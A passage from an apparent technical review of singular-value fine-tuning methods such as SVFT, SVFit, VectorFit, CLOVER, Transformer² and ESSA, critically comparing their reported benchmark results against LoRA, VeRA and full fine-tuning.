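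The best score any method reached on each model is a safer reference than full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, plain SVFT falls short of that score by 12.4 points on Gemma-2B, 3.3 on Gemma-7B and 6.7 on Llama-3-8B. These gaps are lower bounds on how much the restriction lowers the score, since a better-tuned full run might have scored higher still. Tuning only the singular values gets the two larger models most of the way to a good score.

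### Adding off-diagonal coefficients

Lingam and colleagues compared the four patterns. The three wider patterns each trained about 6.4 million coefficients on Gemma-2B, 19.8 million on Gemma-7B and 17.2 million on Llama-3-8B. Each cell gives the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

| Pattern | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.34 / 14.38 | 73.50 / 27.30 | 69.22 / 20.44 |
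| Banded | 47.84 / 15.68 | 76.81 / 29.98 | 75.43 / 24.44 |
| Random | 50.03 / 15.56 | 76.35 / 29.86 | 74.07 / 23.78 |
| Top-k | 49.65 / 15.32 | 76.34 / 29.72 | 73.69 / 23.96 |

All three wider patterns beat the plain one on both tests with all three models. The differences among the three are much smaller. The final paper recommends the banded pattern because it has the best average rank, but the preprint, which compared the patterns only on Gemma-2B, drew a different conclusion: random and top-k did better on GSM8K and banded did better on MATH. With single runs and gaps of about two points or less, neither ranking is secure. (The labels are not secure either. The Gemma-7B scores of 76.81 and 29.98 belong to the banded pattern in this comparison and to the random pattern in the paper's main table.)

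Choosing the off-diagonal coefficients at random worked about as well as choosing them deliberately. If useful changes mostly linked directions of similar strength, the banded pattern should have clearly won. Having a good number of off-diagonal coefficients seems to matter, wherever they lie, but adding more did not always help. In the preprint, increasing the number of coefficients from 3.3 to 6.4 million raised Gemma-2B's GSM8K score by 1 to 2.5 points under each pattern and slightly lowered its MATH score.

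The wider patterns also have far more trainable parameters than the plain one, about 33 times as many on Gemma-2B, which could explain some of their advantage. Lingam and colleagues also used different learning rates in mathematics, 0.001 for the random pattern and 0.05 for the plain one. These differences hardly matter to the question of whether training only the singular values is sufficient, because plain SVFT already trains all of them in the matrices it adapts. Adding trainable parameters would require training off-diagonal entries or adapting more matrices.

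The number of trained parameters cannot be the whole explanation on Gemma-2B, though. When both methods adapted the same five types of matrix, SVFT with 2.98 million randomly placed coefficients scored 47.41 on GSM8K, while rank-4 LoRA with 3.28 million parameters scored 40.60. Even rank-32 LoRA, with 26.2 million, scored 43.06. The advantage disappeared on Llama-3-8B, where SVFT with 16 million coefficients scored 75.32 and rank-32 LoRA with 57 million parameters scored 75.89. Many weak connections between existing directions may suit the smaller model better than a few new directions, or LoRA's settings may have been a poor fit for that model.

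Accuracy also depends on the choice of matrices. On Gemma-2B, with about 0.8 million coefficients, Lingam and colleagues found that adapting two of the feed-forward matrices improved accuracy by up to 10% (relative) over adapting the query and value matrices in attention. Many LoRA-style experiments adapt only the query and value matrices, and a test of singular values with the same restriction could underestimate what rescaling can do.

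### Whether better pretraining helps SVFT more

If fine-tuning mainly reuses directions from pretraining, methods built on those directions should gain more from a better-pretrained model. Lingam and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from many points in pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from steps 39,000 and 143,000, then measured GSM8K accuracy.

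| Method | From step 39,000 | From step 143,000 | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.00 | 30.09 | 9.09 | 43% |
| LoRA | 11.22 | 18.95 | 7.73 | 69% |
| SVFT | 15.08 | 23.19 | 8.11 | 54% |

The SVFT paper concludes that SVFT benefits more than LoRA from better pretrained weights, but its evidence is a difference of 0.38 points between two single runs, which is well within sampling error. Full fine-tuning, which has no special tie to the pretrained directions, gained the most points, and LoRA gained the most in relative terms. SVFT does score about four points higher than LoRA at both stages of pretraining, with a similar number of trained parameters.

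SVFT trained 5.56 million coefficients here, but the model's weight matrices have well under a million singular values in total, so most of the coefficients must have been off the diagonal. The experiment therefore did not test rescaling. An experiment with plain SVFT on the same two copies would test the rescaling hypothesis more directly.

### Frozen directions as a guard against overfitting

Singular-value-only tuning was applied to image models before language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Singular Value Fine-tuning* for few-shot segmentation, in which a model must outline objects of a new class after seeing one or five labelled images of that class. Researchers in this field usually froze the backbone, the main part of the image network, because training it made the model overfit.

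The networks were convolutional, so each layer held a four-dimensional block of weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues flattened this block into a matrix, decomposed it, and replaced the layer with a convolution built from V, then a scaling by the singular values, then a convolution built from U. They trained only the singular values, which make up 0.25% of the backbone's parameters.

Training only the backbone's singular values raised the one-example score of every segmentation method tested on Pascal-5ⁱ, a benchmark that tests on classes absent from training. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent. Gains over a frozen backbone ranged from 0.5 to 2.7 points. For example, PFENet with a ResNet-50 backbone rose from 66.4 to 68.2. On the harder COCO-20ⁱ benchmark, one-example gains with a VGG-16 backbone were below one point, and one of the five-example scores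 fell slightly. Training the whole backbone improved results on the training classes but not on the new ones.

Unlike SVFT, this experiment aimed to stop the network from changing too much. It trained the singular values because they were a small set of numbers that could be changed while leaving the network's visual features in place. This restricted method beat full fine-tuning because the network had to handle classes that fine-tuning had not covered. Training only selected layers or types of convolution gave worse results, so the benefit did not come simply from training less of the network. However, a restriction can raise a score by preventing harmful changes even if it also rules out some useful ones. Later work applied the method to other image models, including *CLIP-SVD*, which applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

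The same effect may help explain the mathematics scores on Llama-3-8B. If full fine-tuning overfit on that model, plain SVFT may have scored higher partly because it could not overfit as badly.

### Only the largest singular values

In *SVFit*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2024) train only the r largest singular values of each matrix and freeze the rest. They argue that the top 10% or even 1% of singular values make up more than 99% of the total, and illustrate this by rebuilding a photograph from its largest components. The measurements behind Transformer² showed that in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the total is spread over many more singular values. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) gives a better reason to train the largest ones, reporting that full fine-tuning mainly amplifies them.

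Most of the SVFit experiments do not test the idea of training only the largest singular values. They use r = 768, which covers all the singular values in the smaller models, which are 768 wide, and three quarters of them in the larger models, which are 1,024 wide. These experiments are therefore better evidence about tuning all or most of the singular values in the query and value matrices.

The results on language understanding are encouraging. On six tasks from the GLUE benchmark, SVFit averaged 85.1 with RoBERTa-base, while full fine-tuning and LoRA both averaged 85.2. With RoBERTa-large, SVFit averaged 88.5, full fine-tuning 88.2 and LoRA 87.8. Each score is the median of five runs, so this comparison is more reliable than the mathematics results, which come from single runs. Lingam and colleagues found that plain SVFT also performed about as well as full fine-tuning on DeBERTaV3-base,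 another small language model. SVFT averaged 88.54 across all eight GLUE tasks, and full fine-tuning averaged 88.25.

Tuning the singular values therefore seems to be enough for these tasks, but not for mathematics. Most GLUE tasks require a label, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and each model also gets a freely trained output layer that predicts the label. The rescaled matrices only have to make the relevant information easier for that layer to use. To solve a word problem, a model has to write a correct chain of steps with its existing output layer, so rescaling has to produce a more complex behavior without the help of a newly trained layer.

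In their image experiments, Sun, Wei and colleagues also trained the classifier alone as a baseline. Averaged over eight datasets, the smaller vision transformer scored 68.4 with only the classifier trained, 84.3 with SVFit and 86.5 with full fine-tuning, so SVFit achieved about 88% of full fine-tuning's gain over the baseline. LoRA averaged 77.6, but most of its deficit came from very poor results on two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft models. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a matrix's leading singular directions and lets them change during training, averaged 84.2.

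Only one experiment varied r over a wide range, from 8 to 768, on the smaller vision transformer. With r = 8, SVFit trained 192 numbers besides the classifier and reached about 93.2% accuracy on OxfordPets (images of cat and dog breeds) and about 98.8% on CIFAR10 (images of everyday objects and animals). The main results, with r = 768, were 97.0% and 98.8%. Training the classifier alone gave 90.3% and 96.4%. A few large singular values were enough for CIFAR10, but on OxfordPets they gave less than half of the improvement that came from training all of them. No comparable experiment exists for a language model that writes out its reasoning.

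### Singular values together with biases

VectorFit, from Hegde and colleagues, trains biases as well as singular values. A bias can shift the output in any direction, including one that no change to the singular values could produce for a given input. But the shift is the same for every input, so it does not connect input directions to new output directions.

To keep training balanced, VectorFit also periodically freezes the lists of singular values or biases that have moved furthest from their starting point, up to five at a time, so that the others can catch up. A frozen list can become trainable again at the next interval.

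Hegde and colleagues tested these ingredients separately on SQuAD, a test in which the model must search a passage for the answer to a question. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. The scores are for DeBERTaV3-base and are given as F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| What training changes | Share of parameters | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
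|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values in attention only | 0.01% | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| All singular values | 0.02% | 91.9 | 85.0 |
| All singular values and biases | 0.08% | 93.0 | 87.1 |
| The same, with periodic freezing | 0.08% | 93.2 | 87.6 |
| Every weight | 100% | 92.7 | 88.4 |

When only the singular values are trained, the model scores 0.8 points below full fine-tuning on version 1.1 and 3.4 points below it on version 2.0. Training the biases too closes the gap on version 1.1 and more than half of the gap on version 2.0. The image experiments show a similar pattern. On RESISC45, accuracy is 92.2% with singular values alone, 94.4% with biases added, and 95.1% with freezing as well, compared with 95.7% for full fine-tuning.

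Much of VectorFit's advantage over plain rescaling comes from training the biases, so its main results are not evidence that rescaling alone is sufficient. Hegde and colleagues did not train the biases alone, so it is unclear how much the singular values contribute when the biases are also trained. This also matters for applying the method to Llama and Gemma models, which have no biases in these layers. All the language experiments used DeBERTa or BART, a model for tasks such as summarising, and none tested mathematical reasoning.

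Hegde and colleagues also compared the weight changes that VectorFit and full fine-tuning produced on a grammar task. In several layers, VectorFit's change had larger singular values. They interpret this as stronger learning, but it could equally be a side effect of the restriction, as in the 2 × 2 example.

### Attention products and the meaning of "only the singular values"

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient and Stable Singular Value Adaptation for Pre-Trained Models*, report that fine-tuning only the singular values, with the singular vectors frozen, beat LoRA by 5.4% across the eight commonsense datasets. This looks like the strongest result for rescaling.

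Their method decomposes products of attention matrices instead of single matrices. In each head, one of attention's parallel units, the value matrix extracts information from a position and the output matrix writes it back into the model's main representation. No nonlinear step comes between the two, so only their product affects the result. In Llama-2-7B, this product has 4,096 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 128, the width of each head. Its singular value decomposition therefore needs only 128 singular values, each with one input direction and one output direction. These frozen directions can replace the original value and output matrices, which avoids most of the extra memory SVFT uses to store U and V for every full matrix.

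Meng, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the method at greater length in *CLOVER*, where they also say that it tunes only the singular values. But their parameter count shows that they train a full 128 × 128 matrix for each head, which has 16,384 entries, only 128 of them on the diagonal. In the feed-forward part, they train a full 64 × 64 matrix for each of 172 blocks. Altogether they train 1,753,088 numbers per layer, exactly as many as rank-32 LoRA in their set-up. Tuning only the singular values would mean training only 19,200 numbers per layer, so about 99% of the numbers they train are off-diagonal coefficients.

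In each head, the spaces spanned by the 128 input directions and by the 128 output directions stay fixed. Within those spaces, training can connect any input to any output and rotate the singular vectors freely. This restricts the model much less than plain SVFT does, but a head still cannot read or write outside its original spaces. Elsewhere in the paper, Meng and colleagues accurately describe the method as learning linear combinations of all the orthogonal directions in a head.

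Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so the query and key matrices have no single fixed product. In these experiments, Meng and colleagues therefore decompose the key matrix on its own, head by head, and use the product only for the value and output matrices.

On the commonsense suite, CLOVER scored 85.2 with Llama-2-7B and LoRA scored 77.6. Across four Llama models, CLOVER's lead over LoRA ranged from 5.7 to 9.0 points. The LoRA scores come from an earlier paper, but Meng and colleagues trained PiSSA themselves, and CLOVER's lead over PiSSA was at most one point on every model. PiSSA's directions can change during training, so freezing the spaces did not noticeably lower scores here. Most of the large lead over LoRA probably comes from the choice of starting directions and training settings.

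The 5.4% in Meng and Zhang's paper very probably comes from the same kind of training, since they use the same wording for the same decomposition. If so, it supports the idea that a model can learn these tasks by recombining directions it already has, but not the idea that changing the strengths of those directions is enough.

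## Reinforcement learning on singular values: Transformer²

SVFT, SVFit and VectorFit all learn from example answers. Trained this way, plain rescaling scored several points below the best results on mathematics. Example answers are hard for a restricted method to learn from, because the model has to reproduce the wording of each solution as well as its result. Reinforcement learning rewards only the result. Sun and colleagues used it to train singular values in SVF, the method inside Transformer², and reported better scores than LoRA with less than a tenth as many trained parameters.

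### How SVF trains the multipliers

In each training step, the model answers a batch of 256 questions using its current multipliers, a list z for each weight matrix. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r of +1 if correct and −1 if not. The REINFORCE algorithm then adjusts the multipliers to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

If π is the original model and π′ the model with multipliers, the quantity that training increases is

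J(z) = E[r · log π′(y | x)] − λ · KL(π′ ‖ π)

where y is the model's own answer to question x. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how much that matters. Sun and colleagues chose λ from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by validation score. Zero was among the candidates, so some of the runs may have had no penalty at all.

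Ignoring the penalty, the gradient for one answer is r times the gradient from supervised training on that answer. The two objectives therefore differ in whether the answer comes from the model or the dataset, and in whether the model also learns from wrong answers.

Half of each training set was used for training and the other half for validation. The final model was the checkpoint with the best validation score.

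 Early checkpoints have barely changed, so a model picked this way seldom ends up far below its starting point.

The method needs only final answers, not worked solutions, and Sun and colleagues argue that freezing the directions keeps training stable with only a few hundred questions. The model must already get some questions right, because if every answer earns −1, training can only push it away from the answers it gives, with no correct answers to push it towards.

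### The comparison with LoRA

Sun and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, MBPP-Pro (short Python programming problems) and ARC-Easy (multiple-choice school science). Scores are per cent accuracy.

| Test | Model | Before training | LoRA | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 | 77.18 | 79.15 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.83 | 44.66 | 49.74 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.29 | 77.26 | 88.32 |
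| MBPP-Pro | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.65 | 67.68 | 66.67 |
| MBPP-Pro | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.50 | 51.52 | 51.52 |
| MBPP-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.81 | 68.69 | 80.81 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.59 | 88.97 | 89.56 |
| ARC-Easy | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 81.65 | 81.19 | 85.14 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 89.10 | 88.55 | 88.47 |

SVF beats LoRA in six of the nine comparisons, ties one and loses two. It improves on the untrained model in seven. The clearest gain is Mistral's 6.9 points on GSM8K. The 2-point lead over LoRA on the smaller Llama model is 26 problems and could be sampling error. The coding differences are even smaller. The coding scores in the table are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the test has 99 problems. If so, LoRA's lead over SVF on the smaller Llama model is a single problem.

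On the 70B model, LoRA lost 8 points on GSM8K and 12 on MBPP-Pro. Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to the small training sets and to solutions that lack a detailed thinking process. A lack of capacity cannot explain them, because LoRA starts from the original model and could have left it unchanged. Much of SVF's lead at this size comes from LoRA making the model worse. SVF adapted only half of the 70B model's layers, to save memory, so its failure to improve coding and science there may be weak evidence about what rescaling can do.

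The table does not include full fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell from it what share of the possible gain SVF recovers. The other baselines are no substitute for that comparison. On GSM8K with the smaller Llama model, DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 78.09, and IA3, which learns multipliers for a layer's activations, reached 78.01.

All three models had also been through post-training before SVF began.

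The directions frozen in Transformer² therefore include any changes made by instruction tuning, whereas the rescaling hypothesis is about directions from pretraining. Before SVF, the smaller Llama model already scored 6.7 points higher on GSM8K than Llama-3-8B did after Lingam and colleagues fine-tuned it with plain SVFT. At most, these results show that rescaling can add a few points to a model that already does the task well.

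### Separating the method from the objective

The main table compares SVF trained with reinforcement learning to LoRA trained to predict the tokens of official solutions, so both the fine-tuning method and the training objective differ. An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates their effects. The MATH scores come from the same models, without further training.

| Method | Objective | Matrices | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH |
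|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 75.89 | 24.54 |
| SVF | RL | Feed-forward | 0.39 million | 78.62 | 24.20 |
| SVF | RL | Attention | 0.16 million | 76.19 | 24.20 |
| SVF | RL | Both | 0.58 million | 79.23 | 25.04 |
| SVF | Next token | Attention | 0.16 million | 60.50 | 18.52 |
| LoRA | RL | Attention | 6.82 million | 57.92 | 15.72 |
| LoRA | Next token | Attention | 6.82 million | 77.18 | 24.12 |
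| LoRA | Next token | Both | 35.13 million | 75.66 | 22.12 |

(The paper prints a ratio of 0.98 to the untrained model beside LoRA's 77.18. The correct ratio is 1.02.)

Neither method is better overall in the four attention-only runs. SVF scores 18 points higher than LoRA under reinforcement learning but 17 points lower under next-token training. The parameter counts are consistent with both methods adapting the query and value matrices, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But SVF's winning run gained only 0.3 points over the untrained model, or four problems, and it beat LoRA because LoRA's score collapsed. When each method is trained with the objective that suits it, LoRA is one point ahead.

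SVF's advantage in the main table therefore depends on the feed-forward matrices, where rescaling added 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues did not try LoRA on those matrices with reinforcement learning. According to *I read the paper and code do you dont have to*, the released code rebuilds only the feed-forward matrices. This is consistent with their contributing more than the attention matrices, but not with the setting that trains both.

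The fall to 60.50 under next-token training is harder to explain. Training only the singular values did not force the drop, since multipliers of 1 would have kept the score at 75.89. The official GSM8K solutions are terse and contain calculator annotations, and training the model to imitate them may have disrupted the way it worked through problems. LoRA training on the same solutions did not cause such a drop, perhaps because it could change the style of the answers with fewer side effects. The settings may also have mattered, since the paper lists six learning rates for LoRA and one for SVF.

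Supervised training of singular values does not always go this badly, as the SVFT results show. Still, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, also found that it learned new tasks less well than LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on eight tasks, including finance, code and summarisation. (They call the method SVF too, but credit it to the 2022 segmentation paper by Sun, Chen and colleagues.)

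### Whether LoRA works under reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues report that, at every learning rate they tried (0.0002 to 0.05), LoRA collapsed at the start of reinforcement learning and never recovered. An example in the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, trains LoRA by reinforcement learning at 0.00005, a quarter of the lowest rate they tried. Learning rates do not carry over exactly between set-ups, but the sweep probably missed the range in which LoRA works.

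The use of REINFORCE may have made matters worse. Under the objective above, every correct answer earns +1 and moves the weights, even when all the answers to a question are correct. These movements cancel out on average, but they add noise to each batch, and LoRA had about 40 times as many trainable parameters for that noise to disturb. Most later work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average, so a question has no effect if all its answers are correct.

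LoRA often does well with GRPO. *FuRA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method that freezes only some of the directions, includes LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the scores are averages over three runs. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
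|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 52.2 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA | 59.6 | 48.3 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.7 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 48.4 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 58.5 | 49.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 58.5 | 49.2 | 11.0 | 4.9 |

On the larger model, the two methods perform almost equally well. On the smaller model, LoRA achieves 80% of full fine-tuning's gain on MATH-500 but only about half on the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each.

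LoRA has also learned from rewards in other experiments. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with LoRA and a GRPO-style algorithm. Their best version solved 43.3% of AIME 2024, up from 23.3%, and matched the best of the fully trained models they re-tested from the same starting point. Training and evaluating it cost about nine dollars. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on failed attempts, reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, although a ratio of final scores makes LoRA look better than it should.

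*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking of training objectives from the SVF ablation. With LoRA on Qwen3-4B-Base and a synthetic counting task, GRPO beat supervised training on the model's own correct answers by 8.4 to 10.9 points. This is not a direct replication, because Sun and colleagues used official solutions as the supervised data, but it is evidence against the idea that LoRA and reinforcement learning work poorly together.

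LoRA does not always come close to full fine-tuning. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO scored 82.3% on GSM8K with LoRA and 87.0% with full fine-tuning. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.3% with LoRA and 69.2% with full fine-tuning. The full runs skipped the supervised stage that came before the LoRA runs, so the starting points differed. These gaps are real, but neither is close to a collapse, and the collapse in the SVF ablation very likely resulted from its settings.

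### Searching for singular values without gradients

ESSA is one of the main later uses of singular-value tuning with rewards. Korotyshova and colleagues first train a LoRA update on example answers. They then decompose its two thin matrices, A and B, freeze the singular vectors and adjust only the singular values. For Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8, this leaves about 1,800 numbers to adjust.

So few numbers can be trained without gradients. An evolutionary algorithm draws a population of candidate settings, scores the answers each one produces, and moves the next population towards the best. At rank 16 this reached 86.7% on GSM8K, above LoRA with GRPO and level with full fine-tuning, but it used 2.7 times as many sampled answers as the LoRA run. At rank 8, with nearly equal numbers of sampled answers, it scored 85.3% and LoRA scored 84.7%.

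Korotyshova and colleagues also trained the same kind of singular values with GRPO on MATH-500. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 51% depending on the rank, while the evolutionary search reached 72% at rank 2. The reported GRPO runs used a learning rate of 0.01, the highest in the sweep, so a higher one might have done better. Still, the search result shows that a good setting of the singular values existed that gradient training did not reach. A low score for a restricted method, including SVF's 60.50, is therefore weak evidence that the restriction caused it.

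The directions ESSA freezes come from supervised fine-tuning, so it does not test the rescaling hypothesis. Rescaling B and A separately can also rotate the singular vectors of their product, so the directions of the combined update are not fixed. The result still suggests that supervised training supplies new directions and reinforcement learning needs to do little more than adjust their strengths.

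### Mixing trained vectors for a new task

Transformer² uses SVF's multipliers as building blocks. It keeps one set for mathematics, one for code and one for science questions, and answers a new prompt in two passes. The first pass decides which multipliers to use and the second produces the answer. Sun and colleagues tested three ways of deciding:

- The model reads a prompt that asks it to classify the question, and the system loads the matching set, or none if no category fits.
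- The model does the same classification with an extra set of multipliers that SVF has trained for the purpose.
- A search finds the best weighted mixture of the three sets, using ten solved examples from the new task. It tries random weights, keeps the best, and samples again around them, for up to 100 rounds.

The tests were MATH, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and ARC-Challenge (harder science questions). The LoRA column shows the best result among the LoRA models trained on the original tasks.

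| Test | Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Prompt | Classifier | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 24.54 | 24.12 | 25.22 | 25.18 | 25.47 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3-8B | 60.98 | 52.44 | 61.59 | 62.80 | 62.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3-8B | 80.63 | 81.06 | 81.74 | 81.37 | 82.61 |
| MATH | Mistral-7B | 13.02 | 13.16 | 11.86 | 11.60 | 13.39 |
| HumanEval | Mistral-7B | 43.29 | 37.80 | 43.90 | 43.90 | 47.40 |
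| ARC-Challenge | Mistral-7B | 71.76 | 75.77 | 72.35 | 74.83 | 75.47 |

Most of the gains are one or two points, and classification lowered Mistral's MATH score. Llama-3-70B has results only for the prompt method, with which its MATH score fell from 40.64 to 40.44 while its scores on the other two tests rose by about a point. The first pass took 13% to 47% as long as the second.

The search results are somewhat too favourable. Sun and colleagues tried several versions of the search and, having no validation set, reported the one that did best on the test questions. The search's HumanEval scores also fit a test of 154 problems, the number left after removing the ten examples, while the other columns fit all 164. Llama's 62.99 would then be 97 correct out of 154. The unchanged model solved 100 of the full 164, so it must have solved between 90 and 100 of those 154, and Llama may not have improved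 at all. Mistral still improves when scored on the same 154 problems, but perhaps by as few as two.

Sun and colleagues argue that multipliers are easier to mix than LoRA updates, because averaging the thin matrices of two LoRA updates separately can destroy both updates. Averaging the products of each update's matrices avoids this problem. Mixing multipliers is equivalent to mixing the full weight matrices, since each new matrix is a linear function of z.

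The mixtures also give reason to doubt that each set of multipliers holds a distinct skill. For both models, the search on MATH gave the multipliers trained on GSM8K the lowest of the three weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that competition problems depend more on logical reasoning than on grade-school arithmetic.

### Llama's multipliers in Mistral

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have matrices of the same shapes, so multipliers trained on one can be applied to the other. Sun and colleagues applied Llama's multipliers to Mistral, using the one for Llama's largest singular value to scale Mistral's largest, and so on in order. As a control, they shuffled each matrix's multipliers before applying them.

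| Test | Mistral unchanged | Llama's multipliers in order | Llama's multipliers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.83 | 42.61 | 41.93 |
| MBPP-Pro | 49.50 | 48.48 | 46.34 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.65 | 81.78 | 80.81 |
| MATH | 13.02 | 11.96 | 10.52 |
| HumanEval | 43.29 | 45.12 | 40.24 |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.76 | 72.01 | 70.82 |

The paper describes this as positive transfer, with benefits on two of the three unseen tasks. Mistral solved three more problems on HumanEval and answered three more questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, but it solved about 53 fewer problems on MATH. The average change over all six tests rounds to 0.0. Llama's multipliers lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by 0.2 points, whereas Mistral's own raised it by 6.9. A search over both models' multipliers did better on HumanEval and ARC-Challenge, but it could use Mistral's own, and its MATH score was still below the unchanged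 model's.

The shuffling result is more consistent, with shuffled multipliers scoring lower than ordered ones on every test and 1.9 points lower on average. The order clearly matters, but it could matter even if the two models shared no skills. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and training has set their multipliers to 1.01 and 1.30. These multipliers change the matrix by about 0.32, but swapping them increases the change to 3.0 because the larger multiplier now acts on the larger singular value. If training moved the strongest directions least in relative terms, shuffled multipliers would do more damage than ordered ones in any model of this shape.

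A stricter control would keep each multiplier's position in the list and its distance from 1, and randomise only whether it is above or below 1. Another would apply Llama's science multipliers to mathematics and its mathematics multipliers to science. If the ordered multipliers still did better, something specific to the task would have carried over. There is little reason to expect this, because the two models learned their directions in separate training runs, so the tenth direction in one may not have the same function as the tenth in the other.

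## Whether the pretrained directions matter or only the small number of parameters

Shuffling Llama's multipliers tested whether their order matters, but not whether the singular directions do. Many tasks may need such a small adjustment that training a few thousand numbers almost anywhere in the weights is enough. If so, a good score from tuning only the singular values is weak evidence for the rescaling hypothesis. The score supports the hypothesis only if training equally few numbers in other directions does worse.

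### The control that the hypothesis needs

To test this, one can replace the singular vectors U and V with random orthonormal matrices P and Q and train

W′ = W + PDQᵀ

where D is diagonal and starts at zero. This trains as many numbers as singular-value-only tuning, and the change can also have full rank. Only the directions differ. If the random version scores just as well, the pretrained directions add nothing.

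The gradient for the i-th entry of D is pᵢᵀGqᵢ, where G is again the gradient of the loss with respect to W. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss in proportion to the sum of the squares of these numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and random directions, that sum is on average 1/4,096 of the sum of the squared entries of G. The singular directions therefore start with an advantage only if the squared diagonal entries of UᵀGV add up to more than this. The learning rate needs separate tuning for each version, because the same rate can have very different effects with different sets of directions.

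A stricter control would keep U and V but change how they are paired, training one coefficient for each uᵢ with a randomly chosen vⱼ. It would use the same directions as singular-value-only tuning and train the same number of parameters. Any difference in score would then come from how pretraining paired input directions with output directions, since singular-value-only tuning preserves that pairing.

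None of the comparisons below matches either design exactly. Some change both the directions and the number of parameters, and the best-controlled ones train a small square block of coefficients instead of a diagonal.

### Random directions: VeRA and RandLoRA

VeRA, short for vector-based random matrix adaptation, adds a product of two random matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix. The random matrices stay frozen, and all the adapted layers share them. Training changes only two lists of scales:

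W′ = W + Λ_b B Λ_d A

The diagonal matrix Λ_d scales the r random directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ_b scales each coordinate of the output. Lingam and colleagues used VeRA as a baseline for SVFT. The table gives the number of trained parameters in millions and accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VeRA parameters | Plain SVFT parameters | VeRA, GSM8K / MATH | Plain SVFT, GSM8K / MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
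| Gemma-2B | 0.63 | 0.19 | 36.77 / 14.12 | 40.34 / 14.38 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 71.11 / 27.04 | 73.50 / 27.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.48 | 63.76 / 20.28 | 69.22 / 20.44 |

Plain SVFT scores higher than VeRA in every comparison, without training more parameters. Its lead is 2.4 to 5.5 points on GSM8K but below 0.3 points on MATH for all three models. On the commonsense suite with Gemma-7B, plain SVFT averages 80.85 and VeRA 79.70, although VeRA trains almost three times as many parameters. More than half of that lead comes from WinoGrande, and VeRA does slightly better on both sets of science questions.

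The two methods also differ in which matrices they adapt. Lingam and colleagues note a limitation of VeRA, that its shared random matrices suit only weight matrices of the same shape. Judging by the parameter counts, VeRA adapted only two feed-forward matrices per layer in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and only the query, key and value matrices in Gemma-7B. When plain SVFT adapted five types of matrix in Gemma-2B instead of seven, it scored 36.39 on GSM8K, slightly below VeRA. SVFT's lead on that model may therefore come entirely from adapting more of the network's matrices.

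Lingam and colleagues also argue that SVFT is more expressive because VeRA uses each random vector in only one term and so cannot reach every target matrix. Only SVFT's wider patterns have this advantage, since plain SVFT also uses each singular vector in only one term.

Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RandLoRA*, asked whether LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning because it trains few parameters or because its change has low rank. Their method adds up many random low-rank products, each with its own trained scales:

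ΔW = B₁Λ₁AΓ₁ + B₂Λ₂AΓ₂ + …

The matrices A and B₁, B₂, … are random and frozen, and Λ and Γ are trained diagonal matrices. With enough terms in the sum, the weight change can have full rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and random products of rank 64, this takes 64 terms and 266,240 trained numbers, 65 times as many as tuning only the singular values.

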